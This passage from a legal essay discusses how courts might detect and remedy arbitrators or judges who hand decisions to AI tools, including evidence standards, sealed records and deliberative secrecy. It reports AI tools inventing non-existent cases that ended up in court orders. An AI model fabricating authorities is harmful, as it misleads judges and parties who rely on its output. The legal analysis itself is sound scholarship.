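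The most important factor seems to be how central the AI's task was to the dispute. If the hotel's arbitrator had used a chatbot to summarise the history of the dispute and the chatbot had got a date wrong, a court following *ARIHQ* would probably leave the award alone. Occupancy, by contrast, was the main point in dispute.

The court will then look for evidence that the judge or arbitrator personally considered that central issue. Disagreement with the source is good evidence, as in *Cojocaru*, where the judge had rejected some of what the family asked for. The hotel's arbitrator accepted part of the gap between the two figures, rejected the rest and gave a reason for each choice. An award that matched the tool's figure exactly would lack this evidence, but the match wouldn't prove delegation because the tool may have been right.

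Notifying the parties lets them correct the tool and makes the arbitrator's account of events more believable. But it can't replace the arbitrator's own work of deciding how full the hotel would have been.

The hardest factor to assess is the effect on the result. LaPaglia's petition relied on *Move v. Citigroup* (2016), in which a federal appeal court annulled an award because one arbitrator was an impostor who was not qualified to sit. The court did not require proof that the impostor had changed the outcome, since nobody could tell whether that had happened. The same argument could apply to an AI tool whose influence cannot be measured. But the impostor was known to have sat on the panel, whereas LaPaglia had not proved that the arbitrator used AI.

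A workable compromise would make the challenger prove that the arbitrator used AI on a central issue without telling the parties. The court would then ask whether the award's remaining reasons lead to the same sum. The hotel award would pass this test. The court would check only that the arbitrator had chosen between the occupancy studies for a stated reason and that the arithmetic followed, without deciding which study was better.

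If the challenge succeeds, the court should usually annul no more than it has to. The hotel and the contractor agree about liability, so only the sum would have to be decided again, as in MINE's case against Guinea. Some courts can return an award to the same arbitrator, which is cheaper. But if the arbitrator really delegated the decision, a new one is the better choice, as the courts in Quebec and the Fifth Circuit concluded. The first arbitrator would probably be anchored to the old sum.

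### A borrowed number leaves no false citation

Most of these disputes began because the help left unusually obvious evidence. A chairman sent an email to the wrong people, an assistant billed many hours, and judges and arbitrators copied text that anyone could compare with the original. In the successful challenges involving AI, the tools' output had included cases and people that did not exist. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes another example, an Oklahoma judge who issued an order citing two non-existent cases and later told an investigator about using ChatGPT for research.

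An arbitrator who adopts an AI's number without saying so leaves no such evidence. Suppose the hotel's arbitrator had asked a chatbot which occupancy rate was right, been told 60%, and then written a sensible paragraph about the three new hotels nearby. If the studies cited were real and the arithmetic was correct, the contractor could check every reference without learning where the 60% came from.

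The test in *ARIHQ* is therefore better at detecting careless delegation than careful delegation. If that arbitrator had asked a clerk to replace the false authorities with real ones, the award would probably have survived, even if a chatbot had chosen the result. Wingate's new precautions have the same limitation. A second law clerk now reviews every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each case it cites. These checks should prevent another *Cousins*, but they won't reveal whether a judge or a chatbot weighed the evidence.

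Better models will make delegation harder for courts to detect. Suppose 100 arbitrators a year let a chatbot decide for them, and it invents an authority in 20 of the awards. If a newer model does so in only two, the number of awards that losing parties can successfully challenge on this ground falls by 90%, although the arbitrators are no more careful than before. A fall in reported cases would then be poor evidence that delegation had declined.

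Even false citations can go unnoticed by the people who need to know about them. *Cousins* remained in the Mississippi order for 13 months after reporters questioned it. The Fifth Circuit said the problem came to light at oral argument, according to Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a hostile commentary that quotes the ruling at length.

There may sometimes be signs that a figure in an award came from an AI tool. The award might use an input that no witness mentioned, such as a variable cost of 37% when both sides said 40%, or a total that doesn't follow from its own inputs. The contractor could also run the same tool and see whether the result matches the award. A match is weak evidence of borrowing for a round number like $700,000 and rather stronger evidence for $713,462. Because a language model's answers vary, failing to get a match would prove very little.

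### Records and the secrecy of deliberations

Better records would make undisclosed use easier to investigate. The arbitrator could keep a dated record of the provisional note, the prompts, every output and the tool's exact version, and deposit a sealed copy with the institution administering the case. The deposit matters because a note that appears only after a challenge proves little.

The Mississippi case is a good argument for leaving the records with someone else. Wingate said the flawed order had been removed so that nobody would cite it, and that the clerk's office would keep a copy. The Fifth Circuit still said it was lucky that the state had attached the original to a later motion, because the public could no longer get it from the court.

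The main objection is that deliberations are secret. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a later round of the stockyards dispute, the Supreme Court held that the Secretary of Agriculture should not have been made to testify about how he reached his decision, just as a judge would not be. If losing parties could demand such evidence, many cases would end with a second trial about the decision-maker. Arbitrators might also stop writing down their doubts and provisional figures.

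In *ARIHQ*, the secrecy of deliberations counted against the arbitrator. Quebec's Court of Appeal had explained that arbitrators must not discuss a case with outsiders during deliberations, so that the award reflects their opinion alone. Sheehan added that a decision-maker who enters confidential material into an AI tool may breach this duty. The judgment goes too far in suggesting that every tool absorbs what its users type and may reveal it to others, because this depends on the product and its terms. But the secrecy rule exists to prevent outside influence, so it would be perverse to use it to conceal that influence.

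Courts could treat an exchange with a tool differently from a conversation between arbitrators, because the tool's answer comes from outside the tribunal, much like an expert's report, while an arbitrator's private notes are part of the deliberations. An exchange can contain both kinds of material, since a prompt such as "I have reached $864,000, so what have I missed?" also reveals the arbitrator's provisional view. A judge could read such a record privately and release only the parts the parties need to respond.

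The record should stay sealed unless the challenger can point to something specific, such as a fact from outside the evidence or a sum that the reasons don't support. The award's statement about Roblox might have met that standard. ChatGPT's opinion of the writing should not be enough, because then any losing party could get the record unsealed by pasting a paragraph into a chatbot.

This duty would not stop an arbitrator from secretly using a private phone, but it would make concealment a clear breach of a rule, which is easier to punish than a vague failure to think independently. It would also protect honest arbitrators. If the contractor alleged that the tool's estimate of $1,800,000 had determined the award, the arbitrator could produce a note, deposited before the tool ran, that recorded a figure of $864,000.
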